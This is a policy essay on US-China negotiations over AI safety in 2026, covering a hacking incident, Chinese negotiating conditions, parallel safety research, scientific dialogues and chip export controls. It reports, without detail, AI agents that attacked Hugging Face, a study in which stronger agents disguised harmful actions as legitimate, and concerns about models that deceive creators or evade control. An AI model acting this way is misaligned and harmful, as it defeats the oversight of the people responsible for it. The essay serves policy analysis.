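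In late August Bessent previewed the same agenda as in May, which was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 8 September he rejected a slowdown, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump called fears about AI a hoax that month. Reuters, quoted in the think tank's proposal, reported that Washington had suggested asking companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

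The US government had become more willing to restrain American companies, mostly before the incidents. The proposal describes a secret and effectively compulsory licensing system for frontier models that had taken shape over several months. The government had also used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. This is evidence for the theory, because it suggests that a government that dislikes regulation will restrict its own companies when it is alarmed enough. But the United States acted alone and asked China for nothing in return.

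### The two conditions from Chinese state television

The fullest Chinese response came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster. Four days earlier, OpenAI and independent investigators had published their reports on the Hugging Face incident with Chinese translations, so much of what an American briefing would have contained was already available in Chinese. The post, titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", mostly attacked Anthropic, but it also set two conditions for talks.

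The first condition was a clear line between genuine threats and technological competition. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, adds that all parties would have to draw the line together. The second was that the United States must prove that any rules bind its own companies equally. The post argued that before asking China to restrict model releases, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish the rules they use to identify users and subject them to outside audits.

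The Center for American Progress finds both conditions promising. It would base the talks on the first condition, and it thinks the United States has mostly met the second, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That view is generous, because the post asked for action by the side that wanted to negotiate, which is the federal government, and the proposal concedes that nobody knows whether federal officials are investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The American licensing rules are also secret, though the post demanded openness. More hopefully, the post also suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

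The first condition can be translated in two ways, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". One published translation has "genuine security threat", while ChinaTalk prefers "genuine safety threat" because the passage is about who gets to decide which models are unsafe. The choice matters for negotiators because a model that doesn't follow its operators' instructions is a safety problem wherever it runs, while a powerful model in a rival's hands is a security problem even if it works as intended.

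### Safety as a pretext

Beijing suspects that Washington will use safety to hold China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) traces this suspicion to years in which American officials cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Xi warned in July against "overstretching the national security concept", in the speech that called for human control. Chinese scholars who favour cooperation share this worry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents, but writes that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments defined by the United States alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

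American companies have added to the suspicion. In a mid-September article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide and acknowledged that this would require China's cooperation. He also proposed measures that he believed would slow China and "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called the argument hostile and contradictory. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also objected. An analysis from Fudan University notes that observers have linked an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause to the company's plans for a stock market listing.

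The best argument for Toner's approach is that an American account of an American failure is embarrassing to give, and therefore more believable than another forecast of catastrophe. People reasonably discount a warning from someone who would gain if they acted on it. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported the Hugging Face incident soberly and at length on 29 August. The next day's attack on Anthropic suggests that a candid account can convince Chinese readers that a danger is real without convincing them that American intentions are good.

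### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

Both presidents could endorse "human control" and mean quite different things by it. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" in AI. Writers generally treat it as the absence of control, so its meaning depends on how they define control.

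In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that control can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used a wider meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power. China's 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework uses the phrase in another sense, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as Geopolitical Monitor notes. The concern there is that terrorists could gain this knowledge, a risk Americans would classify as misuse.

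Arcesati thinks the July speech was the first known time Xi spoke of loss of control specifically in relation to AI, and that he probably meant systems running amok. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, which may mean he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves. But Arcesati doubts that the speech or other signals from Beijing show that China's leaders worry about alignment the way Western safety researchers do.

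There are signs of agreement outside government. Tsinghua CISS argues in another 2026 article that the two countries are starting to agree on the importance of AI safety, citing the heads of leading laboratories on both sides. Chinese policymakers, however, largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Their concern may also be shifting towards jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan describes small surveys of influential people in Chinese AI policy, who ranked the effect on jobs sixth of seven risks in 2024 and second in 2026. Unemployment could also threaten the party's hold on power, but Beijing does not need Washington's help to deal with it.

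### Why both capitals must be afraid of their own projects

The race example in the first section shows what happens if only one government is frightened. Suppose one government estimates p, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, at 10%, and the other estimates it at 2%. With the same invented payoffs, they expect the following.

| What happens | Capital that believes 10% | Capital that believes 2% |
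|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | −1 | 7.8 |
| Both race | −10 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | −19 | −11.8 |

The worried government would hold back if its rival did, because it would get 4 rather than −1. But the calm government does better by racing whatever its rival does. Knowing this, the worried government races too, because racing gives it −10 and holding back gives it −19. Its fear makes it expect a worse result but doesn't change its decision.

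To succeed, a briefing would have to raise the calm government's estimate of the risk above about 5.5%, and the worried government would have to learn that it had done so. An estimate only slightly above 5.5% would not be enough, because each government would then hold back only if it were almost certain that the other would too.

The proposal assumes that Beijing is the side that needs persuading, but in September 2026 it was President Trump who called the danger a hoax. Bessent's remark about a pause also fits the table, since a government that expected its rival to race would say the same thing. The Center for American Progress sees some hope in this, because an offer from China might change the American calculation. China's rejection of Amodei's call for a slowdown seems to support Bessent, but Amodei had combined the slowdown with measures against China. Neither government has publicly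 proposed a slowdown without such measures to the other, so Bessent's claim about China is untested.

The argument about the party's survival has a deeper problem. If the party trusts Chinese laboratories and fears American ones, it has a reason to want American restraint but no reason to restrain China. Suppose each government believes that a race by its own companies alone carries a 2% risk, and that any race the rival joins carries 10%. Both would then fear the same kind of accident. But each would still race, because racing gives it a payoff of 7.8 instead of 4 if the rival is restrained, and −10 instead of −19 if the rival races. Both would gladly sign an enforceable deal worth 4 to each, and both would be tempted to cheat on it.

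Chinese officials' statements fit this pattern rather well. According to Colliander (2026), in *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that the next generation of American models was a serious risk, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Brian Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, takes Chen's article as evidence that Beijing has its own reasons to want stronger governance. But Bloomberg has reported that Chinese officials also see models like Mythos as potential weapons against China. Washington does not share that fear of American power and would not necessarily want to relieve it.

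Beijing may also have come to the talks for reasons other than fear. McGuire thinks Beijing sees the talks as a way to get technology. Bessent told CNBC in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, as TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reports. China's willingness to meet is therefore poor evidence that the two governments fear the same thing.

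### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The best-known case of fear producing agreement between rivals is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Within about nine months they had signed the Hotline Agreement, which gave their leaders a direct link in a crisis, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. McGuire says nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance until then. That is slightly too strong, since both countries informally paused testing from 1958 to 1961, but that pause collapsed, while the 1963 agreements lasted.

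McGuire objects that the crisis left American and Soviet leaders with a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe, while China's leaders have had no comparable experience and are still deeply sceptical of arms control. China's leaders did have a nuclear scare in October 1969, when they left Beijing after fighting on the Soviet border because they thought a Soviet nuclear attack might be coming. They then sought better relations with Washington as a counterweight to Moscow but did not take up arms control, which supports McGuire's conclusion even though the history is not quite as McGuire describes it.

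The Hugging Face incident was a less clear example of a shared threat than the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 each leader could see that his own next order might start a nuclear war. In July 2026 an American company's models attacked Hugging Face, another American company, which then used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack. A Chinese official could follow the incident closely and see it as a reason for the Americans, rather than China, to be more careful.

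The agreements of 1963 are also a modest precedent for slowing a race. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years. China, which was then behind, saw a limit on testing as an attempt to keep it there. It denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers, and it exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

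### Whether an alarming incident slows a race

An AI incident can give a government a reason for restraint, because it is evidence that AI is hard to control. But it can also make the government more afraid of falling behind the country with the most advanced models, because it shows what those models can do.

The two effects can nearly cancel out. In the race example, an incident that raises both governments' estimate of p from 6% to 10% lowers how confident each must be that the other will hold back from 94% to 64%. But if the incident also raises their estimate of the loss from defeat from 10 to 50, each must be 90% confident, so both would be hardly more willing to hold back than before, despite being much more frightened.

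There was evidence of both effects in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, and the governments later announced an incident channel. But SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) points out that neither side agreed at the September summit to slow anything down, and that Trump said afterwards he still intended to outpace China. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Washington and Beijing spent the week of OpenAI's disclosure arguing about whose models the world should use.

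In China, state-led social media channels promoted the news that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for help. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, concluded that defenders must use AI to fight AI. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, concluded that Chinese companies in critical sectors need models they can run and control themselves. Both recommendations are sensible for security, but they also give China more reason to build powerful models of its own.

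In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his own specialised work within a year and fears that a few companies will control the best of it. He keeps working despite this fear because other companies would carry on without him, and because he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

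China's view of the danger may change as its own models improve. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina collection that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of advanced models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and became more attentive as those models approached the frontier. McGuire recommends widening the American lead to make Beijing afraid enough to accept limits. That might well increase Chinese fear of the United States, but if Lu is right, it would also delay Chinese officials' concern about what their own laboratories are building.

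Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that Beijing will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes meaningful action, as it did with climate policy. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would probably do more to change Beijing's view than any briefing on an American accident. But an accident bad enough to do that could also cause the catastrophe that an agreement is supposed to prevent, which is why McGuire refuses to wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

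## Separate safety work with exchange between experts

A government that sees a danger in its own laboratories has reason to deal with it whether or not its rival does the same. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, builds on that idea in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), which proposes "AI safety in parallel". Both countries would keep developing AI, and each would reduce the risks for the sake of its own security. Their experts would exchange methods, partly in the official dialogue and partly in Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between scientists, former officials and other experts who do not represent their governments. Sheehan thinks mutually binding agreements are probably impossible for now and would treat any as a bonus.

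### What the exchanges are for

Sheehan wants the exchanges to make the models built in both countries safer. Experts might compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. The United States has done technical safety research for longer, while China has four years' experience registering and testing models under detailed rules. Each country benefits when the other's developers make safer models, because an accident in either country could harm both.

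The exchanges should also let each government see how seriously the other takes the risks. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will assume that it is sacrificing safety for speed. Sheehan argues that experts can often tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a danger. He does not ask the Americans to believe a Chinese official who says that China is testing for it.

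Governments cannot get this kind of knowledge from an alarming briefing. In the race example, a government that fears a catastrophe will hold back only if it believes its rival fears one too, and technical talks are a reasonable way to find out whether it does. The talks give weaker evidence about what the rival will do, because a government can understand the danger well and still race if it expects the other side to.

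### Deciding what to share

Some safety methods also make models more capable, so sharing them could help a rival win. Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Where a technical exchange seems too risky, the experts could discuss testing in more general terms.

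The race example shows how sharing a safety technique can serve a state's own interest. Suppose the two states are in an even race in which the winner gets 10, the loser gets −10, and a catastrophe gives each −100. The risk of catastrophe is 10%, and half of that risk comes from the rival's models. If sharing a technique makes those models 25% safer, the total risk falls to 8.75%, a gain of 1.25 for the state that shares it. Sharing is then in that state's interest unless it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than about seven percentage points.

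Nobody can measure safety and capability this precisely, though, and a technique's effects may become clear only years later. Training models on human feedback began largely as safety research but later helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. A committee applying Sheehan's test in 2017 would probably have approved the technique and badly underestimated how much capability it would add.

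Sheehan would refuse to loosen American chip controls in return for Chinese safety work. He argues that safety takes sustained effort on a changing problem, and that a government that makes the effort only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only such a trade, Sheehan would have the Americans walk away. This follows from the rest of the plan, which relies on governments doing safety work out of self-interest. But it also rules out an inducement that might get China to do more than it otherwise would.

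### The Brookings and Knight-Singer versions

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopted Sheehan's word "parallel" in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article published nine days before his own. They want technical experts in government agencies to have regular contact, without bargaining. The experts would first discuss the use of AI for hacking or for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors by unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test models before release, get them to do what users intend, and keep them inside secure environments.

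The Brookings agenda leaves out export controls and Chinese access to the leading American models. It includes research on securing open-weight models, but not pressure on China to stop releasing them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. Red lines and limits on release would have to wait until the talks had built some trust. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid the mismatch that MacCarthy and Schonander blame for the failure in Geneva.

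They would model any joint statement on the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. They argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of that announcement. But a statement that only describes what both governments already do cannot make either of them do more.

Christina Knight and Scott Singer, in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), propose a stricter rule for sharing. Experts would explain how to run a test but not what is in it or what it found. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, without revealing its specific tactics. They could also discuss how to use harmless substitutes in a secure laboratory to study whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds faster than published literature does. Experts could discuss filters outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner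 workings.

Knight and Singer cite American government tests in which standard tricks for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems. The tests involved a model from May 2025, so they are weak evidence of today's gap, but they show why Americans might want Chinese safeguards to improve.

Their main precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought its written rules closer to those of Europe and North America. This supports Sheehan's view that a government will regulate a dangerous technology for its own reasons. However, the scandal happened in China, and edited babies offered neither country a strategic advantage.

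### What each country already requires

Both governments have acted on AI without waiting for a deal, though often on risks other than those that worry Sheehan. China has no general AI law. It has instead regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, developers of public-facing systems may have to register both their algorithms and their generative models, and they must disclose how they manage risk. The safety assessments required since 2023 mostly concern politically sensitive content.

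The table lists the main measures of 2026. Information on Chinese regulations comes from AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Information on federal measures comes from Asia Society and from MacCarthy and Schonander.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Bearing on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: ethics review of AI projects | Issued 2 April | Binding | Committees review projects in advance, with extra expert review for some high-risk ones |
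| China: rules on AI companions | In force 15 July | Binding | Little; they mainly protect users, especially children |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September | Guidance | Covers loss of control and self-improving models |
| US: order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models | 12 June | Binding | Keeps dangerous abilities from foreign users |
| US: executive order on frontier models | June | Voluntary for developers | Up to 30 days' access before release for classified tests, mainly of hacking |
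| California: law on frontier AI transparency | In force 1 January | Binding | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

The Chinese document closest to Sheehan's concerns has the least legal force. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, warns that models have begun to improve themselves and asks whether progress could outpace human foresight and control. The committee also calls innovation the first priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards and regulations. There are signs of movement in that direction. AI Safety in China reports that the committee has set up a working group on AI safety and that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark.

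China's checks are therefore compulsory, but they concentrate on the wrong dangers for Sheehan's purposes. The United States tests for hacking, which is more relevant, but participation is voluntary under its published rules, even if the secret licensing system has made cooperation effectively compulsory.

Countries acting only out of self-interest will also skip some worthwhile precautions. In the race example, each country loses 100 in a catastrophe, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about 1 to each. Suppose a precaution lowers the risk that much, but the country that adopts it loses 1.5 by doing so. Neither country will adopt it alone, though if both did, each would gain about 2 for a loss of 1.5. They need an agreement to get that benefit, because each would do better still if only the other took the precaution.

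### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 as a Track 2 channel on extreme risks. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants called for coordinated research and governance.

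The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, went much further. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records agreement on red lines: nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, two of China's main AI developers. In Venice that September, the scientists proposed international emergency agreements and research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and called for verifiable red lines.

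The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on criminals and terrorists. Its statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It called on the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models. It also called on governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay release, and to put these levels in a "legal compact", which would go further than parallel action. The statement mentioned loss of control only as a further risk to prepare for.

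Neither government has adopted the red lines, and OpenAI has since crossed at least one of them by developing the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

The clearest effect on policy is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and research institutes that China launched in February 2025 and presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, trace it to a small group of well-connected Chinese experts who had taken part in international discussions of extreme risks. Yao and Xue Lan, both IDAIS participants, are prominent members. IDAIS was only one influence on the group, which also drew on the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the first two safety institutes were announced, and on an existing debate among Chinese scientists.

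CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, it did not appear set up to test Chinese models itself, and they thought the government supported it mostly to have a part in global discussions. International exchange had thus changed who spoke for China on AI safety more than what Chinese developers had to do. There is no comparable evidence of an effect on American policy. IDAIS reports that its scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but its accounts of the first four dialogues mention no meeting with senior American officials.

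### Pugwash and the 1972 treaty

Supporters of these dialogues often compare them to the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on several agreements, including the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Noema is not a neutral source, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped to organise the Venice dialogue. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but the prize does not show that the conferences led to any treaty.

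The order of events fits the claim fairly well. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that missile defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the same argument when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that reflected it.

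Other explanations fit the sequence of events just as well. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and once Congress had funded an American system in 1969, the Soviet Union had a strong reason to want limits. The argument also reached Moscow through official channels, when McNamara met Kosygin. Pugwash probably helped Soviet experts understand the argument and repeat it at home, but the sequence alone cannot show that the treaty depended on this.

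Pugwash also had better access to Washington than IDAIS seems to have now. Jerome Wiesner attended Pugwash's Moscow meeting in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. IDAIS has comparable links in Beijing, through people such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, but no obvious ones in the Trump administration.

### What exchanges could reveal or hide

A test for a dangerous ability can show a rival what to build. For example, a list of the steps a model must complete to break into a power grid also shows which skills to train. According to the Asia Society analysis, the American government classified its new hacking benchmark partly because the thresholds could reveal how the United States conducts cyber operations. Werbach (2025) adds in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value,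 such as finding unknown software flaws or recruiting spies through persuasion. He argues that neither country is likely to give them up.

Knight and Singer's rule avoids most of this danger by keeping the exchange general, but scientists already publish much general material. AI Safety in China summarises a paper in which a Fudan University team built an automated system for testing AI agents and found that the stronger ones learned to disguise harmful actions as legitimate. Catherine Thorbecke writes in a Jewish World Review column that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. American researchers can read these papers without a dialogue. Official talks would add most where methods are unpublished, but methods are often unpublished because they are sensitive. Practical experience that nobody writes up, such as how to run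 a laboratory study safely, may be the best thing to exchange.

These meetings may also mislead both sides. American officials who met CnAISDA's scientists would be talking to some of the people in China most worried about catastrophic risks, and could easily overestimate how careful Chinese companies are. Chinese officials who met CAISI's staff would be talking to capable testers who cannot block a release. In the race example, a government that holds back because it has misjudged its rival does worse than if it had raced too.

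In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University, Dong asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and riskier. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out what evidence developers should provide before deployment and how outsiders could check it without seeing trade secrets. This would be useful to discuss in Track 2 talks, though it goes beyond the mutual awareness that Sheehan has in mind. The US government, however, has recently moved towards more secrecy about its own tests.

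### The speed of the race

Safety in parallel does not require either country to slow down. If better methods halved the risk of a two-sided race from 10% to 5%, each state's payoff from that race would rise from −10 to −5, a large benefit if they were going to race anyway. But the lower risk also makes restraint harder to sustain. At 10%, a state whose rival holds back prefers to hold back too, because joint restraint gives it 4 and racing alone gives it −1. At 5%, racing alone gives it 4.5, so both states race and end up worse off than under joint restraint.

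Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and says that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. That would presumably mean negotiating the binding commitments that he considers out of reach today. Experts who already knew one another and used the same terms could make this easier, but the Cold War example suggests that such relationships take a long time to produce a treaty. Eight years passed between the first American arguments about missile defence at Pugwash and the treaty of 1972, whereas the scientists in London expected small groups to acquire some of a state's hacking powers within a year.

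## Chip export controls as bargaining leverage

Sheehan would keep American chip controls out of any bargain over safety. Others think the controls are the best way for the United States to get China to accept limits on AI. The controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China, and the United States first applied them to the whole country in October 2022. It could tighten them until China falls so far behind that it wants limits, or ease them in return for Chinese commitments on safety.

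### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

In May 2026, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Chris McGuire argued for tighter chip export controls. McGuire would pair a narrow dialogue on AI safety with a "maximum pressure" campaign that closes every gap in the controls.

1. China joins AI talks mainly to get technology that it needs to catch up.
2. As long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating, it will accept no meaningful limit, and it would probably break one that it signed.
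3. Chinese developers depend on American computing power, so tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
4. A China that far behind would see American AI as a grave threat, and would welcome talks that put even modest limits on it.
5. China would also be likelier to comply, because it would expect superior American models to catch it cheating and Washington to punish it.

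McGuire considers two alternatives. The United States could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises, which McGuire calls a gamble on Chinese goodwill. Or it could keep its current policy and wait, gambling on an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

McGuire wants the dialogue to exclude export controls altogether, so China could not win relief from them by agreeing to safety limits. This differs from the usual use of a penalty as a bargaining chip, where a negotiator offers to lift it in return for concessions. China would gain only some restraint on American AI, so the plan depends on China fearing American models and the United States being willing to restrain them.

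McGuire's evidence for the first step is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where American experts described the greatest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. The complaints show that China badly wants the controls eased. They are weaker evidence of bad faith, since a government that opens with its main demand may just be stating what it wants in return for an agreement.

### How China sees arms control

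McGuire, who was once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, expects China to treat any limit on its AI as a form of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping its commitments. McGuire also doesn't see the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons as a template, because McGuire believes there is no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

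Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, met the same attitude in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

This attitude supports McGuire's second step but undermines the fourth. If Chinese strategists believe that the Soviet Union lost by making concessions, a wider American lead gives them more reason to put off a deal until they have caught up. McGuire has to assume that they would fear American AI enough to make a deal anyway.

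China's nuclear record is more mixed than McGuire's account suggests. China stayed out of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, but in 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, when its arsenal was far smaller than the American one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the chip controls, cites nonproliferation and nuclear testing as proof that Washington can negotiate with China over advanced technology. However, the 1968 treaty let China keep its weapons, and China signed the test ban only after finishing a last series of tests. These limits left China with what it already had, and it would find a freeze on AI that preserved a two-year American lead much harder to accept.

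### Beall's floor and Amodei's coalition

McGuire thinks the United States needs a larger lead before an effective agreement is possible. Beall, writing during the same summit, argues that the United States already has enough leverage for a small agreement. The Chinese advisers, laboratory directors and strategists whom Beall met all complained about American export controls, then about limits on remote access to computing power, then about blacklists, before asking to change the subject from competition to managed risk.

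Beall proposes a "competition floor" below which the United States and China would coordinate on weaponised AI and runaway AI. They would start with one sentence in a joint statement and an official on each side with the authority to build on it. The United States would compete as hard as it could above the floor and tighten the export controls further.

The chip controls were already nineteen months old when the Geneva talks took place, and Washington had tightened them the previous October, which counts against Beall's claim that the talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage". China's complaints about the controls do show that they hurt, but its request to discuss risk is not good evidence that the pressure is working, because Beijing had wanted an AI dialogue for a long time, as McGuire points out.

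Dario Amodei of Anthropic would put similar pressure on China through a coalition of democracies. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that members share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would also coordinate rules on dangerous models, and would keep increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion until, ideally, the whole world joined. In an earlier essay, which The Cairo Review quotes, Amodei hoped that isolated adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which was to give up competing with the democracies in exchange for the benefits of AI.

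These are conditions for joining more than an agreement between two powers. Members would have to reject repression that relies on AI, which Beijing would probably take as a demand to change how it governs. Amodei also opposes selling China chips, including older ones. In January 2026 he compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

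### How far behind China is

McGuire put the American lead at eight months. Sebastian Mallaby put it at three to six months in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with McGuire from earlier in 2026. Mallaby thinks a lead that short matters less than how quickly each country puts its models to use. McGuire agrees that speed of use matters, but says that faster use could not make up for a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months.

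The gap in chips is much larger. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In the debate with Mallaby, McGuire estimated that even on generous assumptions, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip was about a fifth as good as Nvidia's best, and its own plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeenfold within two years. McGuire thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might lack the domestic computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

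American officials thought Huawei could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to a news report quoted by Brussels Report, after estimating only 200,000 for 2025. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 4% figure. If each Huawei chip has a fifth of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, 4% of Nvidia's total computing power means roughly one Huawei chip for every five from Nvidia, which could well be more than a million chips. Still, an official estimate that rises more than tenfold from one year to the next is a good reason to be cautious about any forecast of Chinese output.

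A bigger difficulty for McGuire's plan is that lengthening the American lead takes time. The lead can grow by at most one month per month, and only if Chinese developers make no progress. Going from eight months to eighteen would therefore take at least ten months, and reaching twenty-four would take at least sixteen. If Chinese developers progressed at half the American pace, the same increases would take twenty and thirty-two months. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) quotes analysts who give the United States only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. On those figures, the United States might not hold a longer lead for long enough to use it in negotiations.

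Chinese developers can also narrow the gap without more chips through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. McGuire concedes that they gain more from distillation as American models improve, which partly offsets any growth in the American lead. He still expects the gap to widen as American models help build their successors.

### Washington's decisions in 2025 and 2026

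The United States has alternately tightened and loosened its controls, a record that McGuire called "incoherent" even before the latest changes. The table draws on McGuire's account of the H20 decisions. The dates for the rule on subsidiaries come from International Trade Insights (2025) and from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

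| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Reverses the H20 decision | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries for a year, as part of a trade deal | Looser |
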